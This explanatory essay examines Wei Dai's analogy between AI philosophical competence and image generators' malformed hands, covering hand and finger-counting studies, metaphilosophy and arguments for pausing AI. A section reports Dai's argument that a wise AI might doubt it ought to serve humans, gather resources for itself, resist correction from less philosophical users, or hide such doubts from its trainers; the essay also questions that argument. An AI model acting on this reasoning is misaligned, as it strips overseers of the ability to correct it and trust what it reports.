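# Wei Dai's "AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?": will AI's philosophical competence lag behind its other abilities?

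## What does the analogy say, and what happened to the hands?

In January 2024 Wei Dai published a short essay, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI safety. He expects future AI systems to be very good at science and technology but poor at reasoning about philosophy, and he compares this to the malformed hands that image generators often produced at the time.

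Dai is a computer engineer who wrote the Crypto++ cryptographic library and in 1998 proposed b-money, an early scheme for a digital currency. He has also written for many years on AI safety and on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with the research organisation Forethought, he discusses whether the wisdom of AI systems must lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

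Dai uses the word "philosophy" broadly. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* he starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do when they face confusing questions, or questions they have no other established method of answering. Many questions in ethics and decision theory are like this. Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about such questions. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and for Dai it is mainly the search for an explicit understanding of philosophical reasoning.

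### The comparison

Dai had been experimenting with Stable Diffusion, a program that turns a written description into a picture. It produced impressive landscapes, but it also produced hands that had four or six fingers, had two thumbs, or gripped objects in impossible ways. The difference in quality struck him more than the bad hands themselves.

Dai had come across five explanations for why image generators struggled with hands. A generator has to learn a hand's many poses, grips and viewing angles. Any one picture shows only part of a hand, because objects or the hand's own fingers hide the rest. Most hands in the training pictures are tiny and blurred. Hands also fill so small a share of the training set that a model devotes little of its capacity to them. Dai suspected that the training objective, the error score that a model learns to reduce, made this worse by giving fingers less weight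 than people do. Lastly, developers had not yet collected enough good pictures of hands.

Rewording the prompt and training the model further had helped little, though people had been trying since at least 2022. Dai found two workarounds. One was a separate program that redrew the hands; it made them well-formed, but with little or no regard for what they were holding. The other was to remove every mention of hands from the prompt and put "hands" in the negative prompt, the list of things the generator should avoid. This produced fewer hands, and those that remained looked better, perhaps because the generator defaulted to the most common views. Dai had expected this to fail, but it worked much of the time.

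Even so, he thought hands were "ultimately not a very hard problem" because their anatomy is well understood, anyone can spot a badly generated one, and developers can take more good pictures if they need them. He then applied the same considerations to philosophy.

| Factor | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data is scarce | Yes | Yes |
| Much unhelpful data carries the same label | Yes: most pictured hands are tiny or half hidden | Yes |
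| The subject is a small share of the training set | Yes | Yes |
| People can quickly produce more good data | Yes: they can take photographs | No |
| People understand the principles explicitly | Yes: anatomy and geometry | No |
| People can easily tell how well the output succeeds | Yes | No |

The top half of the table gives reasons to expect a lag. A system that learns from examples will be slow to master a subject with few good examples, many poor ones and little weight in training. The bottom half lists what people could do about the lag once they noticed it, which affects how long it would last. Dai's worry depends on both halves, because a lag in philosophy could be real but brief.

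Wei Dai's worry is about differential progress, in which some kinds of intellectual work advance faster than others. He called the hands a cautionary tale about letting philosophy fall behind science and technology. He also complained that more people were visibly trying to improve AI's hands than its philosophical reasoning. In a saner world, he wrote, large numbers of philosophy professors would be working with AI researchers, and there would be big prizes for good ideas.

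### Whether good data exists at all

A commenter on the post pointed out that "scarce" in the first row can mean two things. Good pictures of hands exist, and the average person can easily tell them from bad ones, with broad agreement, but someone has to find and organise them. In philosophy, there may be no clear definition of "good", in which case nobody can say that good data exists. Dai replied that he was uncertain which was true, gave some credence to each, and might have written the post to cover both without separating them.

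The two cases call for very different work. Dai referred the commenter to a scale of difficulty that he had sketched beneath the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*. Towards the easy end, developers could make a lot of progress by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on selected material) to reason better about philosophy. At the hard end, they would first need a good explicit understanding of metaphilosophy. Dai concentrates on the hard end because he thinks that only a solution there would minimize the risk. He added that success at the easy end could mislead people. Almost nobody trusted AI with philosophy at the time because it was so plainly bad at it, but many more people would if it came to look better than it was. This danger hardly arises with pictures, because a hand that looks right to everybody is good enough for nearly every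 purpose.

Another commenter on the Forum doubted that philosophers could agree on what to put in the training set. Analytic philosophers, who prize explicit argument, and phenomenologists, who start from descriptions of experience, tend to dismiss each other's work as bad philosophy or not philosophy at all. Dai agreed that this was a hard part of the problem. He supposed that if nobody solved metaphilosophy in time, AI developers would filter the data by their own taste "and everyone else hopes for the best".

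### Why hands are hard

The analogy depends on whether image generators really were worse at hands than at other things. John Wentworth doubted this in a comment on the post. His girlfriend, who draws, had told him that hands and faces are hard because people are so sensitive to anything odd in them, while an artist can fudge most of the rest of a picture. If she is right, Dai's landscapes might have been just as wrong as the hands, with errors that people don't notice.

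If Wentworth was right, hands only seemed to lag because viewers notice errors in them more easily, and the analogy would need to change. Philosophy would then resemble the landscapes, with errors that few people notice. That is hardly more comforting, but it is a different argument from Dai's.

Dai answered that any human artist able to paint landscapes of that quality would long since have stopped drawing deformed hands, so the generators were disproportionately bad at hands, at least by human standards. A commenter gave a second answer, arguing that faces are easy because they usually point the same way and have two eyes, one nose and one mouth, while almost nothing about hands is predictable, including how many will be in view. People care about faces as much as hands, yet faces were the first big success of neural image generation.

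The dates support this. NVIDIA released the code for StyleGAN, its photorealistic face generator, in February 2019, according to Which Face Is Real?'s *Methodology*. But some of the early success with faces came from narrow training. AI Weirdness' *This is not cozy* (2020) describes an attempt to retrain the successor program, StyleGAN2, on scenes from a baking show. The program was very good at faces after training on 70,000 pictures of faces alone, but did worse once it also had to draw bodies, tents, cakes and hands. The commenter, however, had also given two generators pictures cropped to show only hands, and had seen no flawless hands come out, although the faces were fine. Viewers' sensitivity cannot explain that difference, so the evidence favours Dai on this point, though it comes from one person's recollection.

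A commenter in the thread also complained that developers had neglected hands. The commenter wrote that people could see hands lagging as early as late 2018, when the first good general-purpose generator appeared, and that the commenter's own group released a dataset of hands in June 2020. Bad hands later became probably the most common reason for rejecting or editing a picture, yet developers still seemed reluctant to build hand datasets or give hands extra weight in training. When Dai wrote his post, all three remedies in the bottom half of his table had been available for about five years, and generators still drew hands badly.

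### Drawing hands, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Dai returned to the thread and reported that AI-generated hands had improved a lot, and published tests support this with some reservations.

The clearest numbers come from Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*. They had a language model draft prompts and kept 500, covering single body parts, gestures, hands on objects, people touching their own bodies and full figures. Eleven people judged whether each resulting picture contained any anatomical error. They found errors in 97.5% of the pictures from SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, and in 45.2% of those from FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model from another company. These rates cover faces and limbs as well as hands, and they depend on the prompts. When FLUX was given 1,250 descriptions of scenes such as dance, drama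 and acrobatics from an independent collection, an automated judge found errors in 22.3% of the pictures, little more than half the rate the same judge found on the 500 prompts.

Neither model was new by 2026, and the evidence on the leading commercial generators is thinner. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether AI can understand faults in generated images, collected images from several generators. Those from Google DeepMind's Imagen 4 had the fewest conspicuous structural defects, while the faulty Midjourney images it kept had mostly hand and limb defects. In *ArtifactLens* (2026), a study of automatic fault detection, "deformed hand" is the most common type of fault in the benchmark images. Human judges disagreed about some of them, such as a hand that was slightly too big or a little finger that might or might not be wrong. In 2026, generators were still most likely to make mistakes in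 hands, but viewers often had to look for them.

### Counting fingers

In the second half of his 2025 comment, Dai described showing four leading AI models a picture of hands with eight fingers in total and asking how many there were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve.

Larger tests found the same failure. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five leading models on pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and the models counted the legs correctly about 2% of the time. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) paired real medical images of rare anatomy with images of ordinary anatomy. Average accuracy across 25 models fell from 71% on the ordinary cases to 28% on the rare ones, while three medical students scored 83% on the rare cases. When shown a hand with extra fingers, the models answered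 "five" 74% of the time.

The models can count, at least up to small numbers. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), two Gemini models scored near the ceiling on photographs of a few ordinary objects. They fail on out-of-distribution cases, ones unlike those they were trained on, in which a familiar thing has an unfamiliar number of parts. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced the internal steps by which one model arrived at "five" for a six-fingered hand. The model went straight from the look of a hand to the number five with no sign of counting, and the paper found nothing inside the model that represented six. Thinking aloud does not reliably fix the problem. In a worked example from *CDH-Bench* (2026), a model starts from the premise that each hand should have five fingers, wavers between counts at length and gets the answer wrong.

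By autumn 2026, results had improved but were still poor. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair showed the same subject, once with the usual number of some part and once with an altered number. The models averaged 91.6% on the usual pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of their errors on the altered pictures gave the usual number. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures after looking for a few seconds. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the usual pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. The best systems may do better, because the main test left out some of the strongest models on the market and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on added about four points in the four models where the team tried it.

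Alzahrani and colleagues made their test pictures with a Google image generator, asking it for such things as a giraffe with five heads and trying again when a picture failed a human check. AI's skill at producing something no longer matched its skill at checking it, since a generator could by then draw a wrong number of parts on request, while models that read pictures still missed the error about half the time.

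### Which remedy worked

If the generators improved simply because they got bigger and trained on more pictures, the bottom half of Dai's table matters less than he supposed. Philosophy could catch up as general capability rose, even without any of the three remedies.

Some of the evidence points that way. The fall from 97.5% to 45.2% between SDXL and FLUX.1-dev is much larger than the fall from 45.2% to 26.8% that Li and colleagues achieved by training FLUX on anatomy directly. But the two base models differ in method and maker as well as in size, and we can't tell from comparing the finished models whether a developer added better pictures of people without saying so. Anatomical training also seems to depend on general capability. The same training moved the weaker SDXL only from 97.5% to 85.7%, and Li and colleagues concluded that their method needs a base model that already gets bodies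 roughly right.

Their experiments are more informative about what closes the remaining gap. The automated judge found errors in 41.7% of pictures from the original FLUX model. Further training on good pictures alone lowered this to 39.1%. Training on preferences between two separately generated pictures, the usual way to train a generator on feedback, gave 41.5%, almost the same as the original model. The rate fell to 29.3% when each pair consisted of a correct picture and a copy with one body part spoiled, so that the two differed only in anatomy. Eleven annotators had checked about 25,000 such pairs and discarded more than half.

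Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *HandEval*, which studied automatic scorers. They had eight experts rate the hands in 100 generated pictures and compared the ratings with those of existing scorers. PickScore and HPSv2, which were built to reflect people's general preferences among pictures, showed almost no correlation with the experts' ratings. A scorer they trained on 48,000 pictures of good and spoiled hands reached a correlation of 0.67. When they used it to guide SDXL, viewers picked the guided model's hands as the best in 56.9% of comparisons, against 19.2% for the original.

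A good deal of the improvement therefore came from the feedback signal, which is whatever tells a learner or its trainer that an output is good or bad, but only after somebody had directed it at hands specifically. Everyone can recognise a bad hand, but this didn't help while the scorers were averaging over the whole picture. Explicit understanding seems to have mattered less, though researchers did use it. *3D Hand Mesh-Guided AI-Generated Malformed Hand Refinement with Hand Pose Transformation* (2025) lists systems that rely on three-dimensional models of the hand or on depth maps of the body. Yet when Wang and colleagues removed the information about finger joints from their scorer, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. Knowledge of anatomy may have been more useful for making the spoiled examples, which Li and colleagues did partly by moving joints in a digital skeleton.

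None of this shows how the big commercial generators improved, and general scaling may well be the main reason. That would weaken Dai's argument, but less than it first appears. Training on more photographs also means training on more correct hands, even if they are small and blurred, because a camera records the fingers that are there. Whether more philosophical text also brings more good philosophy depends on whether anyone can define "good", a question Dai left open.

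The results on counting also give reason not to rely too heavily on scale. Mayer and colleagues found that, within one family of models, going from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) raised accuracy on rare anatomy only from 25.0% to 25.9%. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models did better in most families, but the best of the sixteen models got only 64.6% of the altered pictures right. Scale has helped most with the hands common in photographs and much less with unusual ones. A question with no established method for answering it seems more like an unusual hand than an ordinary one, though nobody has yet shown that the two kinds of difficulty have anything in common.

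## Why does Dai think philosophy is so hard to automate, and what does he fear?

Dai had already linked philosophy to unusual cases in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), five years before he wrote about hands. He argued that a machine learning system extrapolates more or less at random when it meets a case unlike its training data. People do somewhat better, because they sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused instead of answering confidently from habit. His examples are ethical questions, such as whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eye of each of a vast number of people, and whether insects or computer programs that learn from reward deserve moral concern. Nobody's upbringing settles such questions, but people can reason about them, and Dai thinks this reasoning can sometimes lead to a correct answer.

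A commenter on the post thought confusion might be less special than this. Someone who has seen a coin land heads a thousand times will be nearly sure it always does. A single tail makes their beliefs much less settled, so it makes sense to stop betting and find out more. A machine could have this kind of signal too. But Dai's main reasons for pessimism concern the reasoning that comes after noticing a strange case.

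Dai suggested that philosophy may be a fully general way of solving problems, though his argument, that we have no reason to think otherwise, is rather thin. Its great drawback is that it is slow. A person can spend a lifetime on one philosophical problem without becoming very confident in an answer, and humanity has worked on some problems for thousands of years. This is why unfamiliar situations are still dangerous for people, even though we seem to have a general method for handling them.

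Dai thinks that because philosophy is so slow, it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. Philosophers worked out how science should proceed, rather than settling scientific questions one at a time. They did the same for mathematics with logic, and for practical choices with decision theory. The next step would be to use philosophy to find out how philosophy works. Dai recounts in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) that his own interests took this route. He was drawn to science at about ten, then to the philosophy of science, probability and decision theory, and at about 35 he began to ask what philosophers were doing when they came up with decision theory.

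### Why a philosophical debate may never end

A proof settles a mathematical question. Finding one can take centuries, but checking it is comparatively easy, and people need at most a few more rounds to find and repair mistakes. Dai thinks that in philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument that is sure to settle every question. A commenter explained that a reader can check each step of a fully written-out proof quickly and conclusively because it follows an agreed rule, whereas an objection that nobody has thought of yet can refute a step in a philosophical argument, and another objection can refute that one.

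Dai also compared philosophy to a General Turing Machine, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gives its answer and stops, but a General Turing Machine can go back and change its answer. It solves a problem if it changes its answer only a finite number of times and its last answer is correct, even if it never stops running.

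No ordinary machine can always work out how many of ten computer programs will eventually stop rather than run forever. A General Turing Machine can write down 0, run all ten programs side by side, and add one whenever a program stops. It will change its answer at most ten times, and the last number it writes will be right. But we may never know that it has reached that number, because if the answer is 7 after a year, an eighth program might still stop tomorrow.

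Another commenter gave an example from philosophy. For 2,300 years, by the commenter's count, philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, and the definition had to change.

We can prove that the counting machine in Dai's comparison will settle on the right number, but nobody has proved anything like that about philosophical debate, which might keep changing forever or settle on a mistake. If it does either, automating philosophy would be harder than the comparison implies, and it would be less clear what success meant.

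### What machine learning could copy

Dai wrote that someone who owned a General Turing Machine, and had no other way to solve important problems, would want to take it apart, learn how it worked and build copies. If that proved impossible, the owner would put layers of protection around it. For philosophy, protection could mean stopping technological progress by global agreement, or having AI systems take their goals from simulated people who think things over in a safe virtual world.

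A third option is to train a machine learning system on the machine's visible behaviour until it behaves the same way. Dai objected that the machine may have internal workings that nobody can observe, and that unless we already understand the machine, we have no good way to tell whether the copy will reach the same answers as the original.

Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state that affects both. A philosopher who wonders whether insects matter morally will propose arguments, such as one from the structure of their nervous systems, and evaluate her own and other people's. Over the years, this work updates her hidden state, so arguments that used to impress her stop doing so and new kinds occur to her. Her published papers contain many of her arguments and some of her verdicts, but very little about how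 her judgement changed.

Dai thought machine learning might capture how people evaluate arguments, but he expected proposing them to be very hard or impossible to learn because there is so little training data. He expected the same of updating, because nobody can observe the hidden state. One option is to automate evaluation alone, by training a model to judge arguments and having a computer search for the ones it scores highest. Dai gave this some chance of working out well, but the search might find arguments that exploit the model's flaws. A model that never updates would also keep the standards of the people it learned from, including their mistakes.

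The part about proposing has held up least well, since language models can now produce philosophical arguments in any quantity, though it's unclear whether they produce the ones a good philosopher would think of. Dai's point about the hidden state doesn't depend on how fluent the models are. But he offered the three-part model as an illustration, and admitted elsewhere that he was unsure how strong the argument was.

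One commenter proposed a way to proceed without fully understanding philosophy. Researchers could build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and check them against each other and against human reasoning kept out of the training data. If the models eventually kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on answers that most of the models rated acceptable. The models' answers could differ, as long as the other models did not rate them disastrous. Dai replied that this could work but was much riskier than the alternatives he had in mind. The models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test because nobody had yet realised they existed.

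The commenter also asked how anyone could know that they had solved metaphilosophy. Dai said he imagined understanding philosophy at least as well as we now understand what doing mathematics or science consists of. People could recognise when they had met that standard, but his own objection still partly applies, since a theory of philosophy could also fail on problems that nobody has discovered.

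Other commenters doubted that metaphilosophy is easier to solve than particular philosophical problems. People learn to walk long before they can program a robot to walk, and philosophers may likewise have to solve many ordinary problems before they can see what the solutions have in common. Dai answered that people are already at the walking stage, because they know how to do philosophy, just very slowly. He added that a general problem can be easier than a particular one. For example, an AI programmed with a good decision theory might make a complex decision well even if its makers understood little about that decision. Still, he did not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before human-level general AI arrived, and he described the work as having a small chance of a high return.

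### The harms Dai expects

A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* asked Dai what exactly would go wrong if AI did not become philosophically competent in time. He named several dangers. The first was that people would fail to align AI systems more capable than themselves, that is, to make those systems act on the values or intentions people want them to have. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), his list of AI risks he has tried to explain to others, helps to show why. Many researchers hope that AI will do much of the work of AI safety, and Dai believes this work needs philosophical competence, partly because a good alignment researcher has to understand what values are. He has compared the alignment teams at AI companies, which employ very few philosophers, to a group building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists.

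He also fears that people will lack the wisdom to use new technology well. He already sees this in AI development, where some enthusiasts want to speed up because they assume that AI will automatically share their values. He seems more worried about lock-in, where someone uses future technology to make a set of values permanent. Believers in a religion or an ideology might do this to prove their loyalty, without having thought hard about whether they were right. This fits his view that people's morality often comes from competition for status, which can exaggerate some of their values more or less at random. In a June 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, he discussed how such competition distorts important decisions.

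Lastly, developers may optimise AI for persuasion, and people won't know how to defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments that an AI has made convincing.

The same commenter wondered why philosophy deserved special attention, since an AI might also recommend economic policies that look good but are bad. Dai replied that the world can probably recover from bad economic policies. His argument therefore depends on mistakes that nobody can undo. Lock-in is irreversible by definition, and a failure to align very powerful AI could be too. Persuasion is less clear, because people often recover from bad ideas. It would threaten the long-term future mainly if it led people to do something irreversible.

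### An aligned AI that has to decide quickly

Dai does not think alignment in the usual sense would remove the danger. In 2026 he described a scenario he often thinks about, in which an AI far more capable than people is faithful to its user and has to make decisions with large consequences while events move very fast by human standards. It must decide which alliances to join, how to bargain with other AI systems, whether to modify itself, how to treat AI systems that may have interests of their own, and what to do about threats. It must also protect its user from manipulation and decide what to do when the user asks for something that may go against the user's real values.

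Many of these decisions depend on unsolved problems in philosophy. For example, decision theorists disagree about how an agent should reason about threats. Rivals have little reason to threaten an AI that they know never gives in, but once a threat has been made, giving in may leave the AI better off than refusing. Dai also mentions commitment races. If one side can bind itself to accept nothing less than 80% of some resource before the other side acts, the other side may do best to take the remaining 20%. Both sides then have a reason to commit early, before they have thought the matter through, and if both demand 80%, they end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

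In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai lists the connection between bargaining and uncertainty about mathematical facts as a philosophical problem. For example, two AI systems might disagree over resources when the outcome depends on a mathematical fact that neither has worked out yet. Before the calculation, both might agree to split the resources evenly. Afterwards, the side that the fact favours has no reason to share. The question is whether they should make a deal or calculate first.

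The AI in the scenario can't just ask its user, who may be bad at philosophy. It might try to predict what the user would conclude after thinking for a very long time, but Dai supposes that it can't yet do this accurately. So it has to do the philosophy itself, and a mistake could destroy most of the future's potential value.

In another discussion, a commenter replied to Dai that an AI capable of groundbreaking science should be able to see that its philosophy is weak, work on improving it, and keep its options open in the meantime. That would help with questions that can wait, but less with alliances and commitment races, where delaying is itself a choice and may let a rival act first.

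An AI could instead leave the philosophical conclusions to people and only help them explore the arguments. Dai has two doubts about this. The number of arguments grows exponentially. If each one drew three replies, the tenth round of replies alone would contain 59,049. And philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions, so more reading won't necessarily bring agreement. He expects many people to let the AI decide after all as urgent decisions pile up.

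In November 2025 a commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* asked for clear stories of how each unsolved problem would lead to catastrophe even with an aligned AI. The commenter argued that the longer a problem went without such a story, the more likely it was to be harmless. The scenario partly meets this demand by showing who has to decide and why they can't wait. But Dai doesn't trace any one decision to a particular mistake and its consequences, so it is hard to judge how likely the catastrophe is.

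### Would alignment training make AI worse at philosophy?

Apart from a lasting pause in AI development, Dai had mainly hoped for AI that was both aligned with people and very good at philosophy. He later suspected that the goals of alignment and philosophical skill conflict.

Philosophers have not settled metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are objectively true, so Dai argues that a competent reasoner should be uncertain about the nature of values. On several plausible views, an AI should not always serve human values. If there are objective moral truths, the AI should perhaps follow those when people get them wrong. If an agent's real values are the ones it would hold after ideal reflection, an AI's real values might differ from any human's. An AI that takes these views seriously can't be certain that it ought to be aligned with people.

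Dai thinks that a wise person in this position would gather resources that are useful for many purposes, try to avoid moral catastrophes, and wait for moral philosophy to make more progress. A wise AI would seem to have the same reasons to do this for itself, but its developers don't want it to. Training that rewards reliable loyalty may therefore suppress or distort the reasoning that leads to such doubts. The AI might come to deny that moral truths exist, since that view is the easiest to reconcile with being sure about its loyalty. It might say it is uncertain about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. In the worst case, it would keep its doubts and learn to hide them.

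The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence what it does, as Dai thinks they do now. One commenter tentatively suggested that developers could avoid the conflict by dividing the work. Some systems would do philosophical research without thinking of themselves as agents to whom the conclusions apply, others would use the results to plan for people or institutions, and simple tools would follow instructions. This would weaken the conflict if the roles stayed separate, but the planning systems would still have to understand the philosophical research well enough to use it.

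The argument also has a gap, because uncertainty about ethics does not by itself favour acting independently. An AI that is unsure about metaethics has reason to doubt its own judgement as well as that of its users, and could still think it best to accept correction. Dai would probably reply as he does about corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it. He finds it hard to see how to justify accepting correction from people who are worse at philosophy than the AI. That is a serious difficulty if the AI is known to be better at philosophy than its users, but the case for accepting correction is much stronger while nobody can tell which of them is better. Dai was unsure how far the argument should change his expectations.

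### Should AI development pause?

Dai's plan A is to pause or stop AI, and improving AI's philosophical competence is part of his plan B. When a commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* worried that plan B might speed up AI in general, he agreed that this was a major risk. Good philosophy takes precise reasoning and the ability to notice confusion and turn it into useful questions, and these skills are valuable almost everywhere. Dai added that there may not be enough time for the work to succeed, and repeated his warning about AI that only looks better at philosophy. He still thinks people will have to solve the problem eventually, but would prefer that they wait until they are "much smarter on average" and understand philosophy better.

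Dai argues that a long pause could be worth far more than a short one, because AI could go wrong in many separate ways. Suppose a good outcome requires solving five independent problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved. The chance of solving all five is about 3%. A short pause that raised each chance to 60% would bring the total to only 8%. But if a longer pause had already raised each chance to 80%, another ten points would take the total from 33% to 59%. Real problems are not independent and nobody knows the chances, but the example shows how extra time can become more valuable as a pause goes on.

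Decision makers will pause only if they know there is something to wait for. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a problem illegible if it is obscure or hard to understand, or if the people in charge have a blind spot for it. He fears that companies and governments will go ahead once they have dealt with the problems they can see. Solving those problems may then only bring the dangerous moment closer, and he thinks making the hidden ones visible is more useful. One reader replied that AI companies wouldn't use a solution to metaphilosophy even if someone gave them one, because the market wouldn't reward it. Dai said he was very worried about that too, and that some combination of international agreements and regulation would have to override the market.

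Few people have joined him. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* he described the positions of four people he knew. One expected the first very capable AI to make digital copies of human minds, which could do the philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to discuss it. The other two took the problem seriously but spent most of their time on other work.

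A critic who replied to that post called metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", since anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will arrive at it. The critic also doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy, and thought that people who reason at length without testing their ideas against reality usually go wrong. The critic still wanted to buy time, because AI might soon kill everyone. Dai answered that extinction is not the worst possible outcome, and that he was somewhat more afraid of living in a dystopia run by an AI that was aligned only in a narrow technical sense.

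In 2026 another commenter used the complaint about breadth to argue against the pause. The commenter feared that Dai had set a problem so general that it might have no solution, and could then use the lack of a solution to justify a policy with very large downsides without showing why the problem mattered so much. The commenter thought that a mixture of philosophy and politics, including deals between groups with different moral views, could secure perhaps 80 to 90% of the future's value, and that securing all of it was much harder.

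Another commenter replied that AI research should be a portfolio, with at least one person working on metaphilosophy in case everyone else's plans rest on a mistake. Narrowing the question too early would lead researchers back to the plans they were supposed to be checking. The first commenter agreed that some of this work was worthwhile but still wanted a much narrower version of it.

The portfolio argument is a good reason to fund some research, because a few salaries cost little even if the research fails. A pause would require far greater sacrifices, so it needs a stronger argument. Dai would have to show that bad philosophy is likely to cause irreversible harm, and that people would use the extra time to get better at philosophy. The second claim is especially hard for him to defend, because he also believes that philosophy has moved slowly for thousands of years.

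## Will philosophical competence come with scale?

Dai's case for a pause would be much weaker if AI became good at philosophy simply by becoming more capable in general. This is plausible, because language models have learned many skills that nobody set out to teach them. In the longest sceptical comment on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a reader asked Dai why philosophy should be different.

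### Learning from texts and ratings

The commenter first asked how hard Dai thought philosophy was. Did Dai expect AI to match a Harvard philosophy graduate student only shortly before it could take over the world, and did he expect robots that could clean any room, do the laundry and wash the dishes to arrive sooner? The commenter also asked whether AI would struggle to equal the best human philosophers, or whether equalling them would not be enough to avoid a catastrophe.

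The commenter thought a model could become competent at philosophy in a fairly ordinary way. It would learn from the existing philosophical literature, apply its general skills to philosophy, and rely on human judgement for whatever was still missing. Developers can supply that judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a model towards outputs that people rate highly, or through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who won.

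Dai wrote that he was "pretty uncertain" about many of these questions and that this left a lot of room for risk, but he made no forecast of his own. He added that philosophers and AI researchers working together might have concluded there was no danger, but he couldn't see that work happening. This is a good reason to study the questions, but not to expect AI's philosophical competence to lag.

In another discussion, he suggested more specifically that a model might learn to do good philosophy from its training texts and then lose the skill during RLHF, because the ratings would reward arguments that look good to users. The commenter's two sources of competence would then work against each other. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's philosophical reasoning before and after RLHF, provided they had judges who weren't swayed by a persuasive style.

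### Would people notice?

The commenter thought philosophical incompetence would be easier to spot than deception, and that people would not willingly give power to AI systems they knew to be incompetent. For example, nobody would employ an AI as a mathematician if they thought it was bad at mathematics.

The best reply to this is Dai's warning, in the comments on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, that AI might only look better at philosophy. People can withhold trust only while they can see the weakness, and Dai thought it might be hard to talk them out of trusting AI once they had started. The comparison with mathematics doesn't help much, because proofs are much easier to check than philosophical arguments. Dai also suspected that people might discover the weakness only after a company had built the system, when waiting for philosophy to catch up would mean telling investors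 they had lost their money.

The commenter had foreseen that good philosophy might be hard to recognise, but considered this one case of a general problem. RLHF favours any output that fools its raters, whatever the subject, so researchers would do better to look for training methods that reward honest and competent behaviour in general. Dai answered that the world can recover from bad economic policies, which explains why mistakes in philosophy might matter more, but not why philosophy would need its own solution.

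### Leaving philosophy for later, or to science

Another commenter argued that nobody has to make progress on philosophy in advance, because very capable AI could explore it if it had a motive to. In this commenter's view, people only need to avoid losing their influence over the future, and the "industrial production of high quality philosophy" could come afterwards. The commenter compared this to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The commenter wrote that the first powerful AI systems should not attempt that and do not need to.

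This plan doesn't help with commitment races or other decisions that can't wait. It also assumes that capable AI would do philosophy well once it tried, which Dai doubts.

A different commenter hoped that science would take over many philosophical questions. Much of philosophy concerns how minds work, and until recently most of the evidence came from introspection. Researchers are now building artificial minds and examining how they work inside, so they may soon have something to teach philosophers. Dai thought this was a possible approach and asked which questions and methods the commenter had in mind. The commenter had no idea, but thought history suggested that the answers would be strange. When scientists take up a philosophical subject, they often confirm a hypothesis that philosophers had not considered in centuries of discussion. For example, nobody before the twentieth century would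 have taken seriously the physicist Richard Feynman's way of calculating what a particle does by adding up all its possible histories. The commenter therefore preferred to have superintelligent AI extend science, because AI philosophers might only keep adding to the list of possible answers. For ethics, the commenter proposed starting from the biology of human moral behaviour.

Some questions will probably move into science in this way, but others seem out of reach of any experiment. In Newcomb's problem, you can take just a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. People who take only the closed box end up richer on average. Those who defend taking both accept this, but argue that the money is already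 in place when you choose, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more. An experiment would only confirm the average winnings, which both sides already agree on. Similarly, biology might explain why people favour their relatives without showing whether they ought to.

### Ability and disposition

Joe Carlsmith defended a qualified version of competence by default in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Like Dai, he connects philosophy with out-of-distribution cases. People know roughly what "knowledge" or "honesty" means in familiar situations, and philosophy helps them extend these concepts to unfamiliar ones.

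Carlsmith talks about "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind people would endorse on reflection, because he suspects there is no objectively correct way to extend some concepts. In his example, existing moral practice may not settle whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and different ways of extending that practice may give different answers. People may still care about extending it in their own way, even if they can't say what that way is.

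Carlsmith then separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects the capability to arrive eventually by default, because an AI that is better than people at everything will also be better at human-like philosophy. That is close to true by definition, and Dai can accept it, because he is worried about the period before then, when AI may be ahead of people in most fields but behind them in philosophy. Carlsmith grants that timing could matter, since people will rely on earlier systems for safety research.

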